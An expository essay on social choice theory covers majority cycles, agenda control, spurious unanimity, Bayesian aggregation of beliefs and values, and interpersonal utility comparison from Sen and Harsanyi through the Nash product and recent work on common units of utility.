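| A, B, C | 20 | C, B, A | 15 | 5 for A, B, C |
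| B, C, A | 18 | A, C, B | 17 | 1 for B, C, A |
| B, A, C | 18 | C, A, B | 13 | 5 for B, A, C |

None of the 11 members left over ranks B last, so their rankings are single-peaked, and the whole group ranks B first, A second and C third. Feld and Grofman proved that majority rule over three options is transitive exactly when the rankings left over are single-peaked or one ranking makes up more than half of them. They conclude that a small minority with a common line can give a large electorate a consistent ranking if everyone else's rankings are scattered at random. The conclusion depends heavily on that randomness, because a slight imbalance in the other rankings can outweigh a small minority. Several minorities with different lines may also still produce a cycle.

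Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied the same conditions to criteria instead of people. They treated each measure in HELM MMLU, a test of 23 language models on 57 subjects, as a voter that ranks the models. On formal logic, accuracy ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5. Speed ranked Qwen1.5 first and GPT-4 last, and brevity ranked GPT-3.5 first and Qwen1.5 last. These rankings form the same cycle as the town council's. They searched sets of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they also tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on every subject. Whether the rankings are single-peaked therefore depends a good deal on which options and criteria the analyst includes.

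### Two or more dimensions

Suppose the council now has to decide how much to spend on parks and how much on roads. In thousands of dollars, Ana's favourite combination is 40 for parks and 40 for roads, Ben's is 80 and 40, and Cal's is 40 and 80. Between any two combinations, each member prefers the one closer to their favourite on a graph with parks on one axis and roads on the other.

The profile is single-peaked on each question separately, and the middle favourite on each is 40. If the council votes on parks and then on roads, it chooses 40 for each, which is what Ana wants. But Ben and Cal both prefer 60 for each.

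No combination is safe from such a challenge. If a straight line through a proposal on the map has more than half the members' favourites on one side, all of those members would prefer a small move towards that side. An unbeaten proposal must therefore have no more than half the favourites on either side of every line through it. Charles Plott showed in 1967 how restrictive this condition is. In a typical case with an odd number of members, the proposal has to be one member's favourite, and the others must form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one member's favourite can upset this balance.

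Someone who controls the agenda can exploit this. The table shows how far each proposal is from each member's favourite.

| Parks, roads | Ana | Ben | Cal | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| 69, 69 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Cal |
| 69, 12 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ana and Ben |
| 12, 12 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | Ana and Cal |

Three majority votes take the council from 50 and 50 to 12 and 12, which every member likes less than the starting point.

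McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when outcomes vary in several dimensions, majority cycles generally extend over the whole space of outcomes, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. The assumptions are weak, requiring only that members' preferences be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey adds that such a series of votes can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

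The theorem proves that such agendas exist. It does not imply that voting will wander anywhere, though people sometimes read it that way. In the table, the agenda-setter has to know everyone's preferences and choose each proposal carefully, while the members accept tiny gains without looking ahead to the next vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, find that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of members' favourites than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end somewhere central, even when every central point would lose to some other proposal.

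### Keeping only what everyone accepts

A group could avoid cycles by ranking one option above another only when every member does, and leaving all other pairs undecided. This ranking is transitive, like the strict preferences of an oligarchy that includes everyone. But it is incomplete, because it does not rank disputed pairs, which the oligarchy would declare tied.

The ranking that unanimity produces is usually very incomplete. If members ranked options at random, a group of *n* would agree on any given pair with probability 2^(1 − *n*), which is a quarter for three members and 1 in 512 for ten. Real groups have more in common than that, but even single-peaked preferences along a shared line help little. Unanimity then rules out options beyond the outermost favourites, because everyone prefers the nearest of those favourites. It cannot rank any two options between the outermost favourites,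 because the member at the left end prefers the one further left and the member at the right end prefers the one further right.

People may find more to agree on if they leave their reasons aside. In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because they care about the stability of ecosystems, and others because they hope obscure species will yield medicines. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who must decide cases together in little time and are unlikely to settle their deepest differences. Such agreements also make losing easier to bear, because the losers concede a decision without having to renounce their ideals.

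The main objection, like Waldron's worry about toleration, is that such agreements give too little guidance for the next case. People who support species protection for different reasons would disagree about whether to protect a rare beetle with no medical use and no important role in its ecosystem. When people accept each decision for different reasons, the decisions together may also fit no consistent principle, so similar cases end differently. Ronald Dworkin argued that judges cannot know whether a decision is right without asking how its justification fits the rest of the law, and that this question can lead them into abstract theory whether they like it or not. Sunstein accepted that judges sometimes need to go deeper, but denied that they should start there. His argument is persuasive for a group that must decide one case now, but less so for one writing a general rule.

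### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Sometimes people agree unanimously only because they disagree about something else, as with the two duellists. Suppose a project would cost Ana and Ben 1 each, and the world might turn out in one of two ways. In state 1, Ana gains 10 and Ben loses 10. In state 2, the reverse happens. Each thinks the state in which they gain is 80 per cent likely. The figures after costs are as follows.

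| | State 1 | State 2 | What the member expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +9 | −11 | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = **+5** |
| Ben | −11 | +9 | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = **+5** |
| Total | **−2** | **−2** | +10 |

Ana and Ben both want the project. Together they expect to gain 10, but they are certain to lose 2. Adding their results makes sense only if Ana's gains and Ben's losses are comparable, but the problem does not depend on that comparison. Ana benefits on average only if the probability of state 1 is above 55 per cent, and Ben only if it is below 45 per cent, so no single probability could justify the project to both.

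In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2016) imagines a poor country that is offered a free bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to bring a flood of goods and people that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group wants it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave their traditions intact. Mongin calls a unanimous preference spurious when people don't all hold it for the same reasons, and argues that such a preference gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge. A bare preference is not a reason, and if the observer may use only the members' own reasons, those reasons conflict. The observer is not committed to opposing the bridge either.

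Sunstein's judges also agree for different reasons, and Sunstein regards that as an achievement. His view is compatible with Mongin's, because Mongin distinguishes between what a group decides and what is good for it. A decision that citizens make unanimously may be legitimate because they made it, even if their agreement is poor evidence that it will serve them well.

Unanimous support for a voting rule can be spurious in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

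Mongin extends the criticism to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" only the second, but both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin again denies that their agreement should count. This is harder to accept, because nobody in the example is mistaken and everyone will get the outcome they chose. A principle that discounts such agreements would also discount many ordinary compromises.

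With uncertainty, the problem has a mathematical counterpart. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that forms its own probabilities and its own utilities and then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
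- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

They proved that the group must then take its probabilities from a single member.

Ana and Ben's project shows why, in the simple case where the group adds up weighted gains. Let the group give state 1 a probability *q* somewhere between Ben's 20 per cent and Ana's 80 per cent. Let it give Ana's gains a weight *w* and Ben's a weight of 1 − *w*. Before costs, Ana's expected gain is 20*q* − 10 and Ben's is the same amount with the opposite sign. If the project costs each of them *c*, its value to the group is

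(2*w* − 1)(20*q* − 10) − *c*.

By their own beliefs, Ana and Ben each expect a gain of 6 before costs, so both want the project whenever *c* is below 6. For the group always to agree with them, the product of the two brackets must be at least 6. The first bracket lies between −1 and 1 and the second between −6 and 6, so the product reaches 6 only if *w* is 1 and *q* is 80 per cent, or if *w* is 0 and *q* is 20 per cent, which means that one member must supply both the values and the beliefs.

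Relaxing the assumption that individuals maximize expected utility does not obviously avoid the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for a more general class of preferences.

### Which unanimous preferences to respect

Most writers on the problem would rather limit the unanimity condition than give up the group's rationality. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply it only to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Further conditions are needed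 to make every weight positive. With equal weights, Ana and Ben's group puts the chance of state 1 at 50 per cent, expects each of them to lose 1, and rejects the project. The restricted condition allows this because the two disagree about the probabilities.

When a group averages its members' probabilities, the result can depend on whether it does so before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose Ana and Ben learn something that is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. By Bayes's rule, Ana's probability for state 1 rises from 80 to 92 per cent and Ben's from 20 to 43, so their average is now 68. If they had averaged first, to 50, and then updated, they would have reached 75. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires a rational group to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule as well as to maximise expected utility. With some mild further conditions, including a minimal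 form of unanimity, the only possible rules add up members' values but combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, Ana and Ben reach 75 per cent whether they combine their beliefs before or after the evidence.

A group may not need a complete ranking, only a way to tell whether a particular unanimous preference deserves respect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test with two conditions. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it, and there must be at least one probability assignment under which they would all prefer it. Ana and Ben's project fails the second condition because the shared probability would have to be both above 55 and below 45 per cent.

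The test allows people with different beliefs to share risk. In the paper's example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of making $10 million but is unwilling to risk $1 million of her own. Barry, who gives it only a 30 per cent chance, provides the money in return for half the profit. They would still want the deal if both put the chance at 90 per cent, so its appeal does not depend on their disagreement. An observer can apply the second part of the test without knowing what anyone believes.

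The test's weakness is that its result depends on the list of possible states. If we add a third state in which the project makes both Ana and Ben rich, the project now passes even if they both consider that state impossible, because a shared belief in it would justify the project. One remedy is to consider only beliefs that lie between those of the members, as Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong do in a rival proposal. Gilboa and colleagues hesitate to go that far, because if the members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they could all be wrong about what they agree on.

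Both proposals assume that each member has definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the two-part test may be too narrow for people without definite probabilities, who may instead consider a range of probabilities reasonable. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that even two people who accept the same range can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

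Even full agreement on probabilities and values can mislead an observer if members have private information. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both give that answer, the observer can infer that both balls were white and that the number was certainly even. Yet until they heard each other's answers, both people would bet that it was odd, for the same reason and with the same values.

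## What can be proved when gains and losses can be compared

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only members' rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a framework in which a rule can use more, because it turns a list of utility functions, one for each member, into a collective ranking. Some features of the utility numbers are arbitrary, so Sen added an invariance condition, which requires the rule to give the same collective ranking to any two lists that differ only in those features.

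Different views about what is arbitrary lead to different rules. The last column of the table previews the theorems below, which also need further conditions.

| What the utilities measure | What is arbitrary | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only each member's ranking | Everything except each member's order | Dictatorship |
| Each member's gains and losses, with no comparison between members | Each member's zero point and unit | Dictatorship |
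| Gains and losses, comparable between members | Each member's zero point, and one unit shared by all | The sum of utilities |
| Who is better off than whom, but not by how much | Everything except the order of all members' levels on one scale | Priority to the worst off |

The framework suits a planner who evaluates policies for other people better than it suits an election, where voters could exaggerate. In the example that follows, a planner chooses between three options, X, Y and Z, for Ana, Ben and Cal.

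| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

Suppose these utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. The planner then knows that moving from Y to Z gives Ana two-fifths of the gain she would get from moving from Y to X. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when the planner has this information about strength of preference, which Arrow had left out.

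This happens because of the independence condition, which in Sen's framework requires the collective ranking of X and Z to depend only on members' utilities for those two options. For Ana these are 1 and 0.4, but since her zero point and unit are arbitrary, the planner could equally write 1 and 0.99, or any other pair in which the first number is larger. Comparing two of Ana's gains takes at least three options, and independence restricts the rule to two, so the rule has to treat a slight preference for X over Z exactly like a strong one.

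d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that looking at more options at a time does not help. Suppose the ranking of any three options may depend on members' utilities for all three. If there are more than three options in total, this is no weaker than the original condition, because the planner can compare two overlapping sets of three and find that only the shared pair matters. They also prove that giving everyone the same zero point is useless if its position is arbitrary. A zero with a fixed meaning is different. If it marks, say, the level below which a life is not worth living, rules without a dictator become possible.

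### Comparable gains and the sum

Suppose the planner can compare one person's gain with another's loss but cannot tell who is better off. Each member's zero point is still arbitrary, but any change of unit must apply to everyone. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that ranking options by the sum of utilities is then the only rule that meets independence, anonymity and strong Pareto on every profile. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which member has which utility function. Strong Pareto means that one option ranks above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

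Their proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, shows that two options with the same total must tie. The table illustrates it with two lists of utilities that each add up to 9.

| Step | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 1, 3 | 2, 6, 1 |
| Put each list in order | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
| In each position, subtract the smaller number from both | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Put each list in order again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

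Anonymity allows each option's utilities to be reordered. If one option gives Ana 5 and Ben 1 while another gives Ana 1 and Ben 5, swapping their names turns each option into the other, so neither can be better. Subtracting the same amount from a person's utility in both options only moves that person's zero point, so it does not change the ranking. When two options have equal totals, these steps make their lists of utilities identical, so the options tie. If one option has a larger total, the planner can imagine lowering one of its utilities until the totals match. The lowered version ties with the other option, and by strong Pareto the original is better than the lowered version, so the original is also better than the other option.

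A common complaint against utilitarianism is that the sum of utilities does not depend on how utility is distributed. Here the planner cannot take distribution into account, because each person's utility has a separate zero point and the planner cannot tell who is worse off. Maximizing the sum can still lead to equal incomes. If Ana and Ben have the same utility function and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, an equal division of money gives the largest total.

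### Comparable levels and the worst off

A planner might instead know who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Suppose an option would raise Ana's well-being from 1 to 2 and lower Cal's from 9 to 8. In another case, Ana's gain is the same but Cal falls from 900 to 3. The four levels are in the same order in both cases, so the planner must decide them the same way.

The planner must therefore always side with the worse-off person in such conflicts or always side with the better-off one. The planner cannot always declare a tie. If raising Ana to 2 at Cal's expense tied with doing nothing, raising her to 2.5 at the same expense would too, so the two outcomes would tie with each other. But by strong Pareto, the outcome where Ana gets 2.5 is better.

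This argument assumes that the other members do not affect the result. d'Aspremont and Gevers therefore add a separability condition, which requires the ranking to ignore the utility levels of members who are indifferent between all the options. Once they exclude the rule that always favours the best off, only leximin remains. Leximin ranks one option above another if its worst-off person is better off, whether or not the same person is worst off under both. If the worst off are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on. If the numbers in the X, Y and Z table were comparable levels, leximin would rank Z first, because nobody falls below 0.4 under Z.

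Leximin is extreme because, if one person is the worst off under both options, that person's preference prevails however small the gain and however many others lose. This extremism comes from conflicts between two people. Hammond proved more generally, in *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979), that if a rule based on comparable levels is equitable whenever only two people are in conflict, then, given independence and unrestricted utilities, it is equitable in the same sense in every choice. Kevin Roberts proved in 1980 that without separability some position in the order from worst to best off still dictates, though it need not be the lowest.

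Many people would like something between leximin and the sum, such as a rule that gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. One such rule adds up the square roots of utilities. If one option gives Ana 1 and Ben 9 and another gives them 4 and 5, the totals are 4 and about 4.24, so the more equal option wins. But adding 100 to every utility changes the totals to about 20.49 and 20.44, and the less equal option wins. The rule therefore needs a zero point with a fixed meaning, which comparable levels and gains don't provide. Roberts, in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, concludes that even when levels and gains are both comparable, the possible rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

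A philosophical objection to the whole method is that the invariance conditions are stronger than they seem. Adding 100 to every utility could describe a change of scale or a world in which everyone is much better off. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that these look the same in Sen's framework, because it contains only numbers. The arbitrariness of a scale is a good reason to ignore a change of scale, but not a real change in well-being, since someone could reasonably hold that inequality matters less when everyone has plenty. Nebel therefore replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for, and finds that the invariance conditions do not follow from the limits of measurement alone. The theorems are still valid, but their premises need further justification. Nebel accepts that a theory which satisfies the conditions is preferable, other things being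 equal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities without assuming that utilities can be compared between people. His theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), uses preferences over lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, numbers can represent them so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Ana's 0.4 for Z then means that she is indifferent between getting Z for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of X and a 60 per cent chance of Y.

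Harsanyi assumed that the members' and the group's preferences over lotteries all meet these conditions, and that the group respects strong Pareto when it compares lotteries. He concluded that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with a positive weight for each.

If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the group. The group's expected utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities from the two, and it averages the group's as well. A function that preserves averages in this way has to be linear, so the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

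The theorem implies that Z can't come first, whatever the weights. A coin toss between X and Y gives every member an expected utility of 0.5. Cal likes this as much as Z, and Ana and Ben like it more, so the group must prefer the coin toss to Z. A group that maximises expected utility can have this preference only if it prefers at least one of X and Y to Z.

But the choice between X and Y depends entirely on the weights. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, X wins when Cal's weight is below 2 and Y wins when it is above 2. The theorem allows any positive weights because it considers only one profile at a time and does not require a group to keep the same weights when people's preferences change. It avoids Arrow's impossibility for the same reason. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991, Weymark (2012) therefore calls the rules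 that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian".

One can also question the theorem's premises. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. If the group maximises expected utility, it must also be indifferent between giving the dose to Ana and tossing a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that the theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. When members disagree about the probabilities, their unanimity can be spurious.

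In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society chooses between policies. An observer who maximises expected utility will again rank policies by the sum of everyone's utilities. John Rawls later imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but he thought people would protect themselves against the worst outcome, which favours the worst off.

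### Is this the right kind of utility?

Sen and Weymark deny that maximising the sum of these utilities is utilitarianism, even if a group should do it, because utilitarianism concerns the sum of well-being. The utilities come from people's choices between risks, which may reflect caution as well as benefit. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of her well-being. Z, with a utility of 0.4, then gives her a well-being of only 0.16, and she values it more highly than that because it is safe. If the same is true of everyone, adding up utilities means adding up square roots of well-being, which is the rule that gives extra weight to people who have less and that utilitarians reject.

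In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. Their meaning may have determined that Ana was better off with X than with Z, but not whether this difference was larger than the one between Z and Y. Harsanyi offered a way to make the scale precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. In her view, there was no other quantity for him to confuse with utility, so she calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup".

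This reply works only if people have no independent sense of how large their gains are. Sen thought that people do have such a sense and that introspection reveals it. If someone says that a promotion did less for them than a new friendship, they do not seem to be talking about gambles. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think that it vindicated Harsanyi. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi left the weights open.

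### Three ways to set the scale

A group that wants to add or multiply utilities has to decide how one member's numbers relate to another's. The table shows three ways to do this, each of which leads the group to choose a different option.

| Method | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges, then add | **2** | 1 | 1.3 | X |
| Multiply Cal's numbers by 5, then add | 2 | **5** | 3.3 | Y |
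| Multiply the members' gains over their worst option | 0 | 0 | **0.08** | Z |

**Weights from outside.** The planner might measure every gain and loss in hours of free time. Suppose an hour is worth a fifth as much to Cal as to Ana or Ben on the scale of the original table. A gain of a given size on that scale is then worth five times as many hours to Cal, so the planner multiplies Cal's numbers by 5, and Y wins. A legislature could also set the weights, for example to favour people with low incomes. Either way, the weights depend on a judgement that Harsanyi's theorem does not provide. Money is the most common unit, but Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that it favours the rich, who tend to gain less from each extra dollar and can therefore outbid everyone else.

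**Equal ranges.** Relative utilitarianism gives each member's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities. The original numbers already have this form, so X wins with a total of 2, against 1.3 and 1. The method seems fair because nobody gains influence merely by using larger numbers, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice theory gives the example of one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. It is not obvious that a fair rule should count their satisfaction equally.

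The result also depends on which options determine the range. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) uses an example from David Pearce in which a planner chooses for five kindergarten children. Under the first option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the ranges, each extra toy counts as much as the fifth child's life, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. If the ranges also cover possible but unavailable options in which each of the other children dies, each extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second option wins.

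Peitler and Schlag derive each version by keeping expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity, and relaxing one of two other requirements in Arrow's framework. If the planner must also ignore preferences over unavailable options, the ranges depend on the options on the menu. If instead the ranking must stay the same when the menu shrinks, the ranges depend on all possible options. In both versions, the relaxed requirement still applies to options that lie within everyone's range, so only an option that is unusually good or bad for someone can affect how the others compare. The proofs need at least ten possible options for a group of three, and four more for every two people added.

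Counting all possible options handles the children well, but it makes the choice sensitive to remote possibilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both give an unavailable option V a utility of −4 on the original scale, far below Y, while Cal places it somewhere in the middle of his range. Including V makes Ana's and Ben's ranges five times as wide, so their preference for X over Y shrinks to a fifth of its size. This has the same effect as multiplying Cal's numbers by 5, and Y wins. A planner who could decide which options count as possible could justify nearly any decision. Peitler and Schlag raise this objection to an earlier theory by Yves Sprumont.

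**The Nash product.** In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea to whole societies in 1979. The choice doesn't depend on anyone's unit, since doubling Cal's numbers doubles the product for every option. In the example, gains are measured from each member's worst option. X gives Cal no gain and Y gives Ana and Ben none, so both products are 0, while Z's product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08.

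The result depends instead on the starting point. If failing to agree would leave Cal at −1 and the others at 0, the products would be 1 for X, 0 for Y and 0.24 for Z, so X would win. The product also conflicts with expected utility. A coin toss between X and Y gives everyone 0.5 and has a product of 0.125, so the product ranks the coin toss above Z, but Z above both X and Y. Someone who values compromise may accept this ranking, but Harsanyi's conditions rule it out.

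Ignoring units can be wasteful too. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Maximizing the Nash product gives each of them 50 tokens, as it would if their exchange rates were equal. But if Bob can pay Alice, he could take all the tokens and give her half of the $1 billion. Alice would then get $500 million instead of 50 cents, and Bob would still get $500 million. With payments, the division can reflect that the tokens are worth far more to Bob, which is lost when utilities are rescaled. This does not show that splitting the money equally is fair, and a reader objected that it gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate.

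### A unit that everyone shares

In a 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines work out what such a thing would have to be.

Money is the model. Suppose each person's utility is their amount of money plus the value of everything else they have. Giving anyone $10 then raises their utility by 10, whatever else they have. Caradonna and Raines generalise from handing out money to any transformation of outcomes that comes in adjustable amounts. Adding none of it must change nothing, and adding *s* and then *t* must be the same as adding *s* + *t* at once. In symbols, φ*ₜ*(*x*) is what outcome *x* becomes after *t* units are added. The transformation is a unit for a utility function *u* if

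*u*(φ*ₜ*(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

for every outcome *x* and every feasible amount *t*. If the same transformation satisfies this equation for everyone, the utilities have a common unit. The transformation does not have to involve a physical good. For some people, increasing all their possessions by the same percentage always adds the same amount of utility.

A transformation can serve as a unit for a person's preferences only if more of it is always better and adding the same amount to two outcomes never reverses the person's preference between them. Money often fails the second test. Someone might prefer a bus pass to a restaurant meal, but prefer the meal after receiving $1 million. A transformation that passes both tests determines the person's utility function except for its zero point. To measure how much better Ana finds one outcome than another, the planner adds units to the worse one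 until she is indifferent between them, in several stages if there isn't room to add them all at once.

Some lists of utility functions have no common unit. If two people have the same preferences but one's utility is the square of the other's, nothing can always add the same amount to both utilities. If two people care only about their own share of a fixed sum, every change that helps one hurts the other, so they have no common unit however their utilities are rescaled.

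Caradonna and Raines give a test for smooth utility functions when outcomes vary continuously in at least two dimensions. Suppose the council can spend more on parks and on roads. The table shows how much utility each member gains from an extra thousand dollars spent on either.

| | Parks | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Cal | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a gradient, a list of the rates at which a member's utility rises in each direction. By the test, a common unit exists exactly when no set of weights adding up to 1, some of which may be negative, makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero in every direction. These gradients fail the test, because weights of 3 for Cal, −1 for Ana and −1 for Ben add up to 1 and give a weighted sum of 0 for both parks and roads.

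A change that raised every member's utility by 1 would raise this weighted sum of their utilities by the total of the weights, which is 1. But the sum stays the same whatever the council spends, so no change can do this. Conversely, if no such weights exist at any outcome, then at every outcome some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Caradonna and Raines prove that these small changes can be joined smoothly into a single unit, provided the number of independent directions among the gradients is the same everywhere.

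Multiplying Cal's row by 1.5 fixes the problem. Giving parks and roads an extra third of a thousand dollars each then adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility. So a list of utilities can fail the test even when the same preferences, represented on another scale, would allow a common unit.

### Why the sum follows

If people's utilities share a common unit but each person's zero point is left open, gains can be compared between people but levels cannot. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the only rule that then satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity is to add up the utilities. Caradonna and Raines show that this argument still works.

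The original proof assumes that the planner might face any profile of utility functions, and it uses invented profiles at several steps. Here the planner may consider only profiles with a common unit, so the invented ones must have a common unit too. Caradonna and Raines prove that for any finite table of utilities, there are smooth utility functions with a common unit that match every number in the table. Each step of the proof needs only finitely many numbers, so the necessary profiles always exist.

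For the same reason, a table like the one for X, Y and Z is not enough to tell whether a common unit exists. Whether one exists also depends on how the members value other outcomes.

### Several valid units

The same preferences may allow more than one common unit, and the choice between them can change the result. In the parks and roads example, the planner could count in thousands of dollars for parks or thousands of dollars for roads, and both units pass the test. If the planner counts in thousands for parks, an extra thousand for roads is worth half a unit to Ana, two to Ben and one to Cal, a total of 3.5. An extra thousand for parks is worth one unit to each, a total of 3, so roads win. If the planner counts in thousands for roads, parks are worth 3.5 and roads 3, so parks win. In Caradonna and Raines's tax example, the choice of scale also reverses the ranking of two reforms.

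Lotteries over X, Y and Z provide common units too. Moving 20 percentage points of probability away from Z, with 9 going to X and 11 to Y, raises Ana's and Ben's expected utilities by 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01 each and Cal's by 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01. If this shift is the unit, the original numbers are already on a common scale and X wins. Moving 60 points away from Z, with 29 going to X and 31 to Y, raises Ana's and Ben's expected utilities by 0.05 each but Cal's by only 0.01. If this shift is the unit instead, Cal's numbers have to be multiplied by 5 so that it counts equally for everyone, and Y wins. These units exist only because Z is available, since any shift of probability between X and Y alone that helped Cal would hurt Ana and Ben.

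Caradonna and Raines use units like these to connect three theories that economists had justified separately. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone prefers more to less.

| Common unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Shift a fixed amount of probability towards better prizes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
| Shift a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best | Relative utilitarianism |
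| Raise the chances of all prizes except the worst by the same percentage | The Nash product |

The result in the last row comes from taking logarithms of utilities. If everyone's worst prize has a utility of 0, multiplying the probability of every other prize by 1.01 also multiplies everyone's expected utility by 1.01, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. So the Nash product, which seems to avoid comparing people, is equivalent to a sum of comparable utilities on a logarithmic scale.

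In a group that is diverse enough, every common unit is a fixed shift, a percentage change of this kind, or a combination of the two. If *v* is a member's expected utility, the comparable utility is *v* divided by a constant, the logarithm of *v*, or the logarithm of a mixture of *v* and a constant. This partly answers Sen and Weymark, who asked why anyone should add up these utilities and not, say, their squares. The squares have no common unit in a diverse group. The answer doesn't apply to a group as uniform as Ana, Ben and Cal, two of whom have identical preferences, because many other scales would pass the test there.

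### What remains to be chosen

Arrow took from Robbins the objection that adding different people's utilities has no meaning because nothing observable connects their scales. He told an interviewer in 1987, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines provide something to add by using changes in the world as units. Anyone can describe these changes without looking into people's minds, and preferences alone determine whether a given change qualifies as a unit. So not every comparison of gains has to rest on a private feeling or an arbitrary number.

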